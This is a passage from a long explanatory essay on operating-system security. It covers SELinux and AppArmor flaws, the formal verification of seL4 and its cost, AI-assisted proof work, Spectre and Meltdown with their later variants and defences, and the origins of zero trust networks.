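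The comparison is still relevant to economy of mechanism because somebody has to inspect the rules, even though SELinux's designers moved them out of the enforcing code. An unnecessary rule can expose a file as badly as a programming mistake. A person could read all 1,251 of Android's rules, but few people could read Fedora's 96,010 and understand how they interact. Software can help by searching a policy for unwanted paths. In both systems, the trusted computing base includes the entire Linux kernel, because a kernel bug outside SELinux can let an attacker bypass it.

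### AppArmor and the changes since 2023

AppArmor, another security module, is simpler to configure than SELinux. It attaches a profile to each program it restricts and identifies files by path, so administrators don't have to label them. It has been part of the standard kernel since 2010, and Ubuntu, Debian and SUSE adopted it as their default.

SUSE has since begun to move away from AppArmor. Its documentation once said that the company's default would not switch to SELinux in the near future (quoted by rahulsundaram in *Disabling SELinux's runtime disable*, 2023). In February 2025, the related openSUSE project made SELinux the default for new installations of Tumbleweed, its continuously updated distribution (openSUSE, *Tumbleweed Adopts SELinux as Default*, 2025). Users could still choose AppArmor, and openSUSE did not change existing installations.

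In response to the news, lobachevsky (2025) hoped in *Ubuntu next?* that the big distributions would settle on one module. Casey Schaufler, who maintains a different module, replied that SELinux's extremely detailed controls were poorly suited to many problems.

In March 2026 Qualys disclosed nine flaws in AppArmor, some of which let any ordinary local user become root. Abbasi (2026), in *CrackArmor*, dates the flaws to 2017 and counts more than 12.6 million affected business systems, using data from Qualys's own asset-tracking service. He attributes the flaws to mistakes in AppArmor's code and does not think they discredit mandatory access control.

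AppArmor accepts new profiles through special files that only privileged programs should be able to change. Qualys found that an ordinary user could trick a privileged program into writing to these files. The user could then remove the profile that confined a network service, or load one that blocked all remote logins.

In one route to root, the attacker loaded a profile that stopped sudo, a program for running commands as another user, from changing its identity. Sudo then sent an email as root using mail settings the attacker had supplied, which gave the attacker a root shell. Profiles are meant to limit a program's privileges, but this one made sudo dangerous because sudo's safety depended on being able to give up root's identity.

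Kernel developers produced eleven patches for the nine flaws. Johansen (2026), in *AppArmor user's please update your kernels immediately*, told users that only updating the kernel or disabling AppArmor would fully close the route to root.

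## seL4 and the price of a kernel small enough to prove correct

SELinux and AppArmor offer little protection against bugs in the Linux kernel itself. To build a kernel without such bugs, researchers in Sydney designed seL4, which has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. In July 2009 they finished a mathematical proof that the C code does only what its specification allows. Anderson had asked in 1972 for a mechanism small enough to analyse completely, but Project Guardian never delivered one for Multics.

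### What a microkernel leaves out

Linux and Windows run their file systems, network code and device drivers in the processor's privileged mode, where one mistake can expose the whole machine. A microkernel keeps only the work that needs privilege, mainly switching between programs, controlling memory and passing messages. The rest runs as ordinary programs called servers, each in its own memory. To read a file, an application sends a message to the file server, and the kernel carries the request and the reply. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) puts Linux at 26 million lines of code and seL4 at about 9,000.

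seL4 controls access with capabilities, the unforgeable tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder had described. The kernel keeps them in protected tables, so a program can use its capabilities but can't alter them. Five of the six system calls require one, and the sixth only lets a program give up its turn on the processor. Suppose two applications use the same file server. Each holds a capability to send it messages, and the kernel attaches a different number, called a badge, to each capability. The server receives the badge with every message and so knows which application is asking. A third application without a capability can't contact the server at all.

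seL4 records which capability came from which in a tree, so that copied capabilities are easier to revoke. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it can follow the tree and cancel every capability that refers to that block.

### What the proof covers

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proves that the kernel's C program refines its specification. This means that whenever the two are in matching states and the program can move to a new state, the specification can also move to a state that matches the new one. If the two start in matching states, every run of the program therefore matches a run that the specification allows. For example, the program might store a queue of waiting tasks as a chain of pointers, while the specification treats it as a simple list. The proof would have to show that the chain still represents the right list after every operation.

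The team did this in two stages, with a detailed design between the specification and the C code. People wrote the proofs, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step. The result covers hostile programs too, because the model lets user programs do anything the hardware permits. If the proof's assumptions hold, no user program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or overflow one of its buffers.

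Before the C proof began in earnest, student projects and work on another version of the kernel had uncovered 16 defects. The proof uncovered another 144. Many of these were typing mistakes or misreadings of the design, and many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

This was the kind of proof that Boyer and Moore had found lacking in the Orange Book, which required verification only of the design. The proof didn't remove Neumann's worry that the specification might be wrong. Klein and colleagues acknowledged that a cynic could say the code now had precisely the same bugs as the specification, but they replied that the specification is much shorter and easier to reason about.

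Later work, brought together in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014), proved two security properties. Integrity means a program can't change data unless its capabilities allow it, and confidentiality means it can't learn information without permission. Confidentiality was harder to prove because the original specification left some choices open, and a kernel that based those choices on a secret would still have satisfied it. The team had to change the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next, and remove the choices that users could observe. The proof also exposed other ways for programs to signal to each other. The guarantee applies only if anyone building a system on seL4 configures it to close them.

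Another proof connected the C code to the binary that the processor runs. According to microkerneldude, the blog of seL4 designer Gernot Heiser, this removes the risk from a faulty or compromised compiler. It therefore protects at least the kernel from the kind of compiler trapdoor that Karger and Schell described in 1974.

The proofs still assume that the hardware works and that the assembly code, start-up code and cache management are correct. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the original proof covered all but 1,200 of the 8,700 lines of C, and that those 1,200 were start-up code. The confidentiality proof does not cover what a program can infer from its effect on the caches.

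### Person-years and dollars

Designing and writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years. The correctness proof took another 20.5 person-years. Nine of those went into general tools and libraries, and 11 into proofs specific to seL4. Including libraries and generated proofs, the proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for every line of C. The security proofs added 4.1 person-years. Work on the binary, on a faster message path and on a formal description of how capabilities are distributed brought the total to about 31 person-years.

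Klein and colleagues put the cost of the original kernel and its correctness proof at $362 per line, or about $3.1 million in total and $139,000 per person-year. They compared this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for EAL6, the second-highest assurance level in the Common Criteria, which would come to $8.7 million. The 2009 paper had given the EAL6 figure as $10,000 per line. The team later called this an "embarrassing typo", although the paper's $87 million total was also based on it. Even the corrected comparison is rough, because it sets one research team's labour costs against an unsourced industry estimate. But EAL6 does not require a proof that extends to the code, so seL4 offered stronger evidence for what looks like less money.

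The comparison with ordinary software is less favourable. In microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), Heiser wrote that seL4 had cost only two to three times as much as Pistachio, a similar kernel without a proof. But Pistachio took about six person-years and seL4 took 22.7, nearly four times as many. Leaving out the nine person-years spent on tools gives Heiser's ratio, but that is fair only for later projects, which can reuse them. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of this kind to take eight person-years, including its proof, at $127 per line.

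### Why nobody can do this for Linux

The 26 million lines that Biggs and colleagues gave for Linux are about 2,990 times seL4's 8,700. Multiplying seL4's effort and cost by that ratio gives 68,000 person-years and $9.4 billion. At the lower cost expected for a second kernel, the total is 24,000 person-years and $3.3 billion. Linux has grown since 2018, so its present size would raise all these figures. Heiser estimated in microkerneldude's *microkernels really do improve security* (2018) that developers had already put tens of billions of dollars' worth of time into Linux, so on this arithmetic proving it correct looks almost affordable.

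Heiser called verifying Linux "completely out of the question" because verification effort grows with the square of a program's size. On that assumption, if a second seL4-sized proof takes the expected six person-years, a proof of Linux would take about 54 million.

The reason is invariants, facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does. In seL4, for example, if a capability to reply to a program exists, that program must be waiting for a reply. The team proved more than 150 invariants, and most of the work in the larger stage of the proof went into them. Every operation in the kernel has to preserve every invariant. If doubling the code doubles both the invariants and the operations that might break them, there are four times as many combinations to check.

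The square law is only a rule of thumb. Much of Linux consists of largely unrelated drivers, and proving them separately would take far less work. But any Linux driver can overwrite the rest of the kernel's memory, so separate proofs would require first moving the drivers out of the kernel, as a microkernel does. Linux also runs kernel code on many processors at once. The seL4 team avoided this, and mostly kept interrupts off inside the kernel, because concurrency makes proofs much harder.

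### The cost of changing verified code

Each change to seL4 requires repairing any parts of the proof it affects. Klein and colleagues' examples show that the number of lines changed doesn't reliably predict how much work this takes.

| Change | Writing the code | Repairing the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local speed-up | About a day | 2–3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones | 1 day | Under a week |
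| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use capabilities for replies | Under 5 percent of the code | About 1 person-year |

The reply capabilities took a lot of work to verify because the kernel had to create and delete them in the middle of other operations, which broke several invariants the team had already proved. A company that ships new features every few weeks would find such delays hard to accept. But the team no longer had to fix programming errors in the verified code, and fixing such errors takes up much of the effort in ordinary maintenance.

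### Speed was a smaller problem

Early microkernels had a reputation for being slow, and IBM lost about $2 billion on Workplace OS, a microkernel-based system. Calling a server on a microkernel takes two switches between programs and four switches into or out of privileged mode, compared with two mode switches for a call to a monolithic kernel. In 1993 Jochen Liedtke showed with his L4 kernel that these switches could be very fast. Biggs and colleagues put a typical L4 message and its reply at 500 to 800 processor cycles, a fraction of a microsecond and a tiny part of the time most services take.

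Trying to prove a kernel correct had also made it slow. A UCLA project in the 1970s had to simplify its kernel so much that it ran about ten times slower. The seL4 project therefore aimed to be no more than 10 percent slower than the fastest kernels. In 2009, before the team had proved seL4's message path correct, a one-way message took 224 cycles on seL4 and 206 on the rival OKL4 kernel, on the same test board. Fixing a few defects that the proof uncovered raised seL4's figure to 259, and further tuning lowered it to 227, 10 percent slower than OKL4. An unverified version took 188 cycles, so verification still meant some loss of speed, because the proof lagged behind the newest optimizations. These tests measure only the kernel's message passing, not the speed of a complete system.

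Real-time control was an exception. The team could guarantee only that seL4 would respond to an interrupt within 481 microseconds, although the longest delay they observed was 95. They estimated that an unverified version could get down to 60, close to the 41 they calculated for QNX, a commercial microkernel. To reach 60, they would have had to let interrupts break into more of the kernel's operations, and proving the extra invariants would have taken a lot of work.

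### Drivers, old software and a helicopter

A proven kernel is of little use to someone whose printer or network card doesn't work with it. Moving drivers out of the kernel limits the damage they can do, but somebody still has to write them. Sculpt OS, a desktop system built from the microkernel-based Genode components, borrows many of its drivers from Linux and runs them, bugs included, outside the kernel. OSnews' *Sculpt OS 26.04 released* reports that updating to the drivers from Linux 6.18 made the system compatible with most modern Intel PCs. Sculpt can also run whole operating systems in virtual machines.

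DARPA (formerly ARPA) tested this approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers moved the software on its mission computer onto seL4 and left the camera software in an ordinary Linux system inside a virtual machine. Even with full control of the Linux system, professional attackers could not break out of it and disturb the flight. As Anderson had warned, a failed attack can't prove that no flaw exists. But the engineers had improved the helicopter's security without rewriting all its software, which makes the result relevant to other old systems.

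### How many Linux flaws would a microkernel stop?

Biggs and colleagues examined all 115 Linux flaws that a public database rated critical as of late 2017. They imagined an operating system built on seL4 with all of Linux's functions, running an application that needed the network, stored files and the screen. Two of them independently judged how each flaw would affect that application, and the third settled disagreements. They had too little information to classify three of the flaws.

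| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the flaw | 33 | 29% |
| Removes it if the kernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
| Attacker can only stop a service | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| No effect | 5 | 4% |

One flaw in the first group was in a driver for wireless devices. On Linux, an attacker could use it to crash the kernel and perhaps run code with the kernel's privileges, but on seL4 the attacker would control only the driver. A flaw in how some phones handled memory pages belongs in the second group because any kernel has to do that work, and only a proof would rule out the mistake. seL4 would not protect against a flaw in a touchscreen driver that let an attacker replace the software that starts the phone. The attacker would be in control before seL4 began to run, which breaks one of the assumptions behind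 its proofs.

Biggs and colleagues emphasize that 96 percent of the flaws would no longer be critical, but that figure includes 43 flaws that would still expose or corrupt some data. The 40 percent that would be removed altogether is a better measure of the benefit. Most of that 40 percent came from moving code out of the kernel, and the proof added 11 percentage points.

The hypothetical system has no bugs in the new boundaries between its servers, and the application running on it encrypts its own files and network traffic so that it doesn't have to trust those servers. Few real applications were written that way. Heiser, one of seL4's designers, also had a stake in the result. The study gives a reasonable picture of what a well-built system could achieve, but not of what would happen if Linux's developers tried to build one.

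### Who was still paying in 2026

Manufacturers routinely use QNX in safety-critical products, which shows that companies will buy a microkernel. Proving a kernel correct has depended much more on government funding. The Australian government helped fund the original seL4 work through the research centre NICTA. Specialists in seL4's proofs founded Proofcraft in 2021, and the company has done much of the later work. Proofcraft's *News* (2026) credits support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, DARPA and Germany's Cyberagentur. Digital cancelled its VAX kernel because it didn't expect enough customers, but these agencies can pay for proofs without needing to recover the money through sales.

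The work has also taken a long time. Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design, in August 2026, more than 13 years after the team first proved the property on an older Arm processor. That June, it finished the correctness proof for a version of seL4 that lets critical and less critical programs share a machine, though so far only on RISC-V processors. Customers such as carmakers need that feature for real-time control.

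Until 2026, systems with seL4's confidentiality guarantee had to give each group of programs a share of processor time that was set at build time and could not change while the system ran. Proofcraft said this made the protection hard to use in practice. seL4 15.0.0 lets a system switch between schedules, for example to give virtual machines longer turns while they start up.

A good proof doesn't guarantee that others will adopt the kernel. In October 2026, Sculpt OS switched from outside microkernels to one that Genode's developers had written. According to its release notes, quoted in Phoronix's *Sculpt OS 26.10 Released*, the new kernel solved long-standing problems with scheduling and memory management. Even developers committed to the microkernel idea may prefer a kernel they can change to suit their system.

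### AI and the cost of proof

Few programmers can write proofs like those for seL4, so researchers have tried to automate the work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small language model on about 200,000 explained steps from seL4's proofs, excluding those used for testing. The model proved 51.67 percent of 660 seL4 theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06 percent with GPT-4, but on a different set of 340 theorems, so the gap does not measure the improvement exactly.

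The test also left out some of the hardest work. Much of the effort in the original project had gone into discovering which invariants the kernel needed, but Zhang and colleagues gave the model each theorem, along with relevant definitions and facts that people had already proved. More general models had trouble even when given the theorem. In an example from *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two reasoning models recognized that they were working on seL4 but could not correctly use one of its specialized proof commands.

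In November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues reported in *AlphaProof Code* that they had used AI agents to prove security properties of the code library behind the Signal messaging app, down to its machine instructions. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, more than 13 times the 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications that seL4 had accumulated by 2014. A separate program checked the proofs, so nobody had to trust the agents' reasoning.

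Chaudhuri and colleagues think AI can make verification practical for real systems. Their result is strong evidence that people no longer have to write such proofs by hand. The number of lines is a poor measure of effort, though, because a machine may write much longer proofs than a person would. Signal's library also differs from a kernel, which has to manage hardware and keep hostile programs apart. People still have to check that the agents proved the right thing. The Signal proofs depend on the correctness of about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, roughly three times the length of seL4's C code.

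## Spectre and Meltdown: shared hardware kept for speed

seL4's confidentiality proof leaves out the processor's caches. In January 2018 researchers published two attacks that use this gap. Meltdown and Spectre let a program read memory that belongs to the kernel or to other programs, and neither needs a software bug. They rely on parts of the processor that exist only to make it faster.

### How a processor runs ahead

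A cache is a small, fast store inside the processor that holds copies of recently used data. Fetching data from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles, so a program runs much faster when its data is already in a cache. Intel processors typically have three levels of cache. Each core, one of the chip's separate processing units, has two levels to itself, and all the cores share the third.

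Speculative execution uses time the processor would otherwise spend waiting. Suppose a program must compare a number with a limit before it continues, and the limit has not yet arrived from memory. The processor's branch predictor guesses the result from the results of earlier comparisons. The processor saves its registers and continues as if the guess were right. If it was, the program has gained time. If not, the processor restores the registers and discards the work, so the program's results are the same either way.

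A side channel reveals information through a physical effect of a computation, such as the time or power it takes. Caches are a side channel because anyone can time a read. An attacker removes a piece of shared data from the cache, waits while the victim runs, and then times a read of that data. If the read is fast, the victim has used the data.

### What discarded work leaves behind

When the processor discards work, it restores the registers but not the cache. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with a harmless program. The program set aside 256 pages of memory, one for each possible value of a byte, and then caused an error. The next instruction, which should never have run, used the number 84 to choose a page. The processor had already started on that instruction and discarded the result, but when the researchers timed a read from every page, only page 84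 was fast, because it was still in the cache.

In a Meltdown attack, the number is a secret from the kernel. Operating systems used to place the kernel's memory in every process's address space and mark it off limits. This saved time because the processor could keep the same memory map when a program called the kernel. On Linux and Apple's OS X, the kernel's part of the address space also covered all the physical memory in the machine. When a program read a forbidden address, vulnerable Intel processors raised an error, but later instructions could use the value before the error took effect. Those instructions left a trace in the cache, as in the harmless example. The hardware checked the access, as complete mediation requires, but acted on the result too late. Lipp and colleagues read memory at up to 503 KB per second, and their attack worked on Intel designs going back to 2010.

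Spectre tricks a victim into reading its own memory, which it is allowed to read. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) describes two main versions. In one, the attacker sends the victim valid requests until the branch predictor predicts that the victim's safety check will pass, then sends an invalid request. The processor continues past the check, reads data that the request should never have reached, and leaves a trace before it detects the error.

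In the other version, Spectre v2, the attacker trains the predictor from his own program. The predictor identifies a jump by only part of its address, so jumps in the attacker's program can affect where the processor predicts a jump in the victim's program will lead. The attacker can direct the processor to any piece of the victim's code that leaves a useful trace.

Kocher and colleagues demonstrated Spectre on Intel processors and on Samsung and Qualcomm phone chips, and confirmed that it applied to AMD's Ryzen. They also wrote a JavaScript program that could read the memory of the browser process running it. This danger made Chrome's Site Isolation urgent. Spectre is harder to use than Meltdown because the attacker must tailor it to the victim's software, but it affects more kinds of processor and is harder to fix.

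### A shared variable in every processor

The cache and the branch predictor are the kind of shared variable that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about, since every program that runs on the machine changes them. To follow least common mechanism strictly, a processor would have to give each program its own copy of both, or clear them whenever it switched programs. Separate copies take up space on the chip, and clearing discards the cached data and branch history that make programs fast.

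A program can't replace the cache as it could a shared library, and its programmer may not know what the cache reveals. Processor manuals define what each instruction does to registers and memory, but they barely covered the traces that discarded instructions leave elsewhere. Kocher and colleagues found an instruction that seemed to stop speculation on Intel chips, although Intel had never promised that it would. After reading a draft of their paper, Intel's engineers said they would change the instruction's definition to include this behavior.

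Protecting the caches alone would not be enough. Kocher and colleagues pointed out that programs also compete for the memory bus and multiplication circuits, and that delays in either can reveal what another program is doing. They wanted the manuals to specify what information a processor may leak, so that hardware and software developers could work from the same assumptions.

### Lampson's confinement problem

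Researchers had known for decades that shared machines can leak information. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The program could encode the data in its bill. It could also alternate between calculating and using the disk, while an accomplice on the same machine watched the system speed up and slow down. Lampson called the second method a covert channel because nobody had intended it to carry information.

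The supervisor could block covert channels by controlling how much load the program put on the system, for example by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk operations. Lampson recognized that this might take a lot of computing resources, and that customers who could tolerate some leakage could use fewer by limiting how fast a channel could carry data. He also doubted that anyone could find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

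Steven Lipner examined the performance penalty two years later in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*. To close timing channels, each program seemed to need a clock that advanced only with its own activity, and even then users would still have their own sense of time. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarize his conclusion as an "unreasonable performance penalty" for closing covert channels.

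Specialists in military systems continued to study the problem. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a 1992 paper, treats such channels as flaws in systems that hold data at several levels of secrecy, and considers what they mean for those systems' design. The paper had to be rewritten because some very knowledgeable readers had misunderstood earlier versions.

Sibert, Porras and Lindell examined the chips used in ordinary personal computers in *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture* (May 1995). They identified design properties that could have unwelcome results in secure systems, and reported errors that made some versions of the processors undesirable for such systems. They also criticized the imbalance in scrutiny between hardware and software protection, which they found harder to justify as hardware became more complex.

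### Did the designers accept the risk or miss it?

Processor designers in the 2000s could have known that caches leak information. Kocher and colleagues cite two cache attacks from 2005, including one on AES encryption by Daniel Bernstein, who also wrote qmail. Attacks through branch predictors had appeared by 2007. Processor makers kept sharing caches and branch predictors between programs, and most customers wanted the speed. Together with Lipner's conclusion about cost, this history supports the view that the industry knowingly accepted some leakage.

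But the known leaks were more limited. Lampson's covert channel needs a program designed to send the data. The early attacks on encryption worked because the victim's ordinary calculations touched different parts of the cache depending on the key, and programmers could rewrite the calculations to avoid this. Spectre makes a victim program reveal other data through instructions that the processor runs on a wrong guess and whose results it then reverses. According to Kocher and colleagues, people had assumed that this reversal kept wrong guesses from affecting security.

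Other evidence suggests that the danger was hard to see. Products from Intel, AMD and several makers of Arm chips all had the weakness behind Spectre. In July 2017 a researcher named Fogh tried to read kernel memory from an ordinary program and published a "negative result". Less than six months later, Google's Project Zero and the academic teams had each found ways to do it.

The most plausible reading is that designers accepted small leaks and failed to see that speculative execution had made them much larger. This is an inference from published research, and the manufacturers' internal design discussions would be better evidence. Kocher and colleagues blamed the industry's long focus on maximizing performance, which could have encouraged designers both to accept known leaks and not to look for worse ones.

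### Where the cost of the defences falls

The main defence against Meltdown removes nearly all of the kernel from each program's address space. Its developers called it KAISER, and Linux adopted a version known as kernel page table isolation (KPTI). The kernel loads at a random address to make its bugs harder to exploit, and according to *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020), KAISER was originally designed to keep programs from discovering that address. This earlier work gave the makers of Windows, Linux and OS X a head start, and all three had written versions by the time Lipp and colleagues published the Meltdown attack.

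With KPTI, the processor must change its memory map whenever a program calls the kernel and again when the call returns. A program that mostly calculates makes few calls, so it loses little time. A busy database or web server calls the kernel constantly to read files and send data, so it is delayed much more often. Crossing protection boundaries also slowed Multics and the early security kernels.

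Spectre has no comparable single repair. A compiler could insert an instruction after every safety check to stop the processor from running ahead, but Kocher and colleagues expected this to make programs much slower. Protecting only the sensitive routines would not work, because an attacker can use unrelated code in the same process. Users would also need new versions of all their old programs. Intel and AMD later added hardware defences that keep some predictions separate between privilege levels, and a barrier that the operating system can use to clear them.

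### New ways around the defences

Intel processors record whether each branch prediction belongs to an ordinary program or to the kernel, but *Branch Privilege Injection* (Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, 2025) showed that they update these records with a delay. If a program enters the kernel at the right moment, the processor can label the program's prediction as the kernel's. Rüegge and colleagues used this flaw to read kernel memory on up-to-date Linux systems across six generations of Intel processors, at up to 5.6 KiB per second on the Raptor Cove design. This is roughly 90 times slower than the fastest Meltdown attack, but still fast enough to read short secrets such as passwords and encryption keys.

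VMScape, another attack from ETH Zurich, targets cloud computing, where a provider runs several customers' virtual machines on one server. A program on the host, such as QEMU, provides each virtual machine's disks and other devices. Linux already cleared predictions when it switched between processes, but QEMU can take over from a virtual machine without such a switch, so a malicious customer's predictions could still be in place when QEMU ran. *Virtual-machine escape* (Root, 2025) reports that the researchers read the host's memory at 32 bytes per second on an AMD Zen 4 processor. At that rate, an attacker who had located a 256-bit (32-byte) encryption key could copy it in one second.

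Root says that newer Intel designs block the current version of VMScape. The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* page has a more cautious list of affected processors, which includes Intel's Alder Lake and later. Linux now clears the predictions before QEMU runs, but to limit the slowdown, it does so only if a virtual machine has used that processor since the last clearing.

In August 2026 Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT presented TONTOU, which exploits the brief interval between clearing the predictor and using it. They make the processor's timer interrupt the kernel during that interval, and the interrupt handler fills the predictor with bad predictions again. Karger and Schell had exploited a similar gap in Multics.

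The complete TONTOU attack works only on AMD's older Zen 2 design. Clubic's *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* gives its speed as 5.47 bytes per second and its accuracy as about 92 percent. The attack found the system's password file in five of ten attempts, and successful runs averaged 18 minutes. Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack* reports that AMD released a patch for Linux. Intel paid the researchers a bounty but planned no further defence because it thought a real attack would depend on too many conditions.

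A month later, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported Branch Target Reuse, an attack from the VUSec research group in Amsterdam. It affects just-in-time compilers, which translate code into machine instructions while a program runs. Browsers use them for JavaScript, and Linux has one in its kernel. When the compiler replaces old instructions with new ones at the same address, the processor may still follow a prediction it learned from the old ones. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives expected leak rates of 5.4 to 5.7 KB per second on two recent Intel designs. The Linux developers and Oracle responded with mitigations, while Mozilla chose to focus on keeping websites in separate processes.

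Spectre also affects newer processors built on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. Researchers in Germany and Belgium tested commercial RISC-V chips that run instructions out of order. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that the SiFive P550 and T-Head's C910 and C920 were vulnerable to all the major kinds of Spectre. On the C910, the researchers read kernel memory at 338 bytes per second. Software defences for Intel and Arm chips don't carry over directly because RISC-V designs vary so much.

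### Small repairs and a 20 percent gain

Most of the measured costs of the recent repairs are low, though they depend on the work and on who did the testing.

| Defence | What was running | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's update for Branch Privilege Injection | Standard benchmarks, tested by Intel | Within normal variation |
| The same update | The researchers' tests on an Alder Lake processor | Up to 2.7% slower |
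| Software alternatives to that update | The researchers' tests on several Intel processors | 1.6% to 8.3% slower |
| Linux's repair for VMScape | Light work | About 1% slower |
| The same repair | Heavy use of disks or networks | About 5% slower or more |
| Spectre protection in Intel's graphics software | Calculations on a graphics processor | Up to 20% faster without it |

The first figure comes from Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025), and Techzine reports the researchers' figures. The two don't necessarily conflict, since a worst-case loss of 2.7 percent could be hidden by the variation in an ordinary benchmark. Linux Journal's *VMScape* relies on unnamed reports, so its figures are less certain. The pattern still makes sense, because a virtual machine that uses its disks heavily hands control to QEMU more often, so Linux has to clear the predictor more often.

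The graphics figure concerns a protection that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, decided to drop in 2025. Intel's Compute Runtime lets programs use a graphics processor for general calculations, and Ubuntu's version included its own defences against Spectre. Slashdot's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel Graphics Security Mitigations To Boost GPU Performance* says Canonical planned the change for Ubuntu 25.10. A gain of 20 percent means the protection had been reducing speed by up to a sixth.

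Canonical and Intel agreed that the Linux kernel already protected against Spectre, so a second defence in the runtime was no longer worth the lost performance. Users running a modified kernel without those patches would see a warning. Wccftech's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel GPU Security Mitigations To Improve Graphics Performance* notes that Intel already shipped its official versions of the runtime with the protection disabled. Bruce Schneier agreed with the trade-off in Schneier on Security's *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025). Because the decision left the kernel's defences in place, it is weak evidence that users could safely do without those as well.

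### Strangers on the same server

Root makes a reasonable case for accepting some leakage on a personal computer. Someone who has already installed malicious software there can steal files or record passwords, which is far easier than a Spectre attack. Techzine also reports that Intel knew of no criminal use of Branch Privilege Injection. But browsers still need protection, because they run strangers' code whenever someone opens a web page. The lack of known attacks is also less reassuring because, as Lampson observed in 1973, a program that leaks data generally leaves no sign that it has done so.

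Cloud providers have less room to accept the risk. They rent space on the same machine to customers who are strangers to each other, and an attacker can become a customer by renting a virtual machine. Turning on every defence reduces the work each server can do, but leaving some off exposes customers to attacks from others on the same machine. Customers bear this risk, although they can't see who shares their machine and may not know which defences the provider uses.

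The danger is greatest when two programs run on one core at the same time, as many processors allow, because they share its predictors and inner caches. According to the Linux kernel documentation, complete protection against VMScape on such a processor requires a setting that stops one program's predictions from affecting the other's. If the setting is off and the hardware doesn't provide equivalent protection, Linux prints a warning, and the operator has to decide whether to turn the setting on.

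Core scheduling is a more general approach. The provider puts each customer's programs in a group, and Linux lets two programs run on the same core at the same time only if they belong to the same group. If a customer has just one program ready to run, the other half of the core stays idle even when another customer is waiting. Providers whose customers keep both halves busy lose little capacity. Core scheduling does not separate customers who use the core one after another, so Linux still has to clear the predictors between them. It also leaves the outer cache shared by every core.

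A customer who wants stronger separation can rent a dedicated host, a physical server with no other customers on it. This also stops other customers' programs from sharing the outer cache, but the customer pays for the whole machine even when it is idle. IBM's customers in the early 1970s often protected secrets in much the same way. A dedicated host does not protect the customer's own programs from each other, so a company that runs outsiders' code on it still needs the other defences.

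## Zero trust networks: checking every request again

Companies long protected their office networks by putting a firewall, a device that filters traffic, between the internet and their own machines. They assumed everything behind it could be trusted. Zero trust designs drop this assumption and check requests for files and applications wherever they come from.

### The perimeter

On a time-shared computer, one supervisor could check every access because all the files were on that machine. A company network spreads files over many machines, and checking traffic at the network's boundary takes much less work than checking it at each machine. Rose, Borchert and colleagues write in *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) that US federal agencies enforced mostly fixed rules at a few "choke points" because this achieved the most for the effort.

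Perimeter security gave up complete mediation. Individual servers might still require a password, but a user who had logged in to the internal network could generally reach many resources. An attacker who had taken over one employee's laptop could reach them too, and then move from machine to machine. Rose and colleagues compare the perimeter to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted.

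Kindervag (2010), in *No More Chewy Centers*, illustrated the danger with the case of Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. He knew the clients' passwords, and a criminal gang offered him $60 for each credit report. Cummings left the job in 2000, but the gang used a laptop he had set up to keep downloading reports until 2002. They stole about 30,000 identities. The bureaus never noticed the theft, which came to light only when one of their customers, Ford's finance company, reviewed its bills. Saltzer and Schroeder meant complete mediation to prevent this kind of lingering access.

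Another of Kindervag's examples is less convincing. Cynthia Whitehead reactivated the records of more than a dozen former employees in her company's payroll system and collected their wages, about $300,000 over three years. Her job gave her access to those records, so she would probably have passed a check on each request. Requiring a second person to approve each change, which is separation of privilege, would have been a better defence.

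### From the Jericho Forum to Google

In 2004, the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security managers, publicized the case against relying on the network perimeter and called its alternative "de-perimeterization". The Defense Department had a similar plan, "black core", which focused on securing individual transactions.

Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, named the approach "zero trust". He wanted organizations to secure access to every resource regardless of location, enforce least privilege, and inspect and log all network traffic. Inspecting and logging traffic is a form of compromise recording. An intruder will find it harder to alter a log kept on separate network equipment than one on the hijacked server.

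Google began rebuilding its access controls after Operation Aurora, a 2009 cyberattack, according to BeyondCorp's *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*. Ward (2014) explains in *BeyondCorp* that Google was removing the need for a privileged internal network and moving its corporate applications to the internet. Employees reach these applications through an Access Proxy (Cittadini, Beyer and Saltonstall, 2016), and being in a Google office no longer gives them special access.

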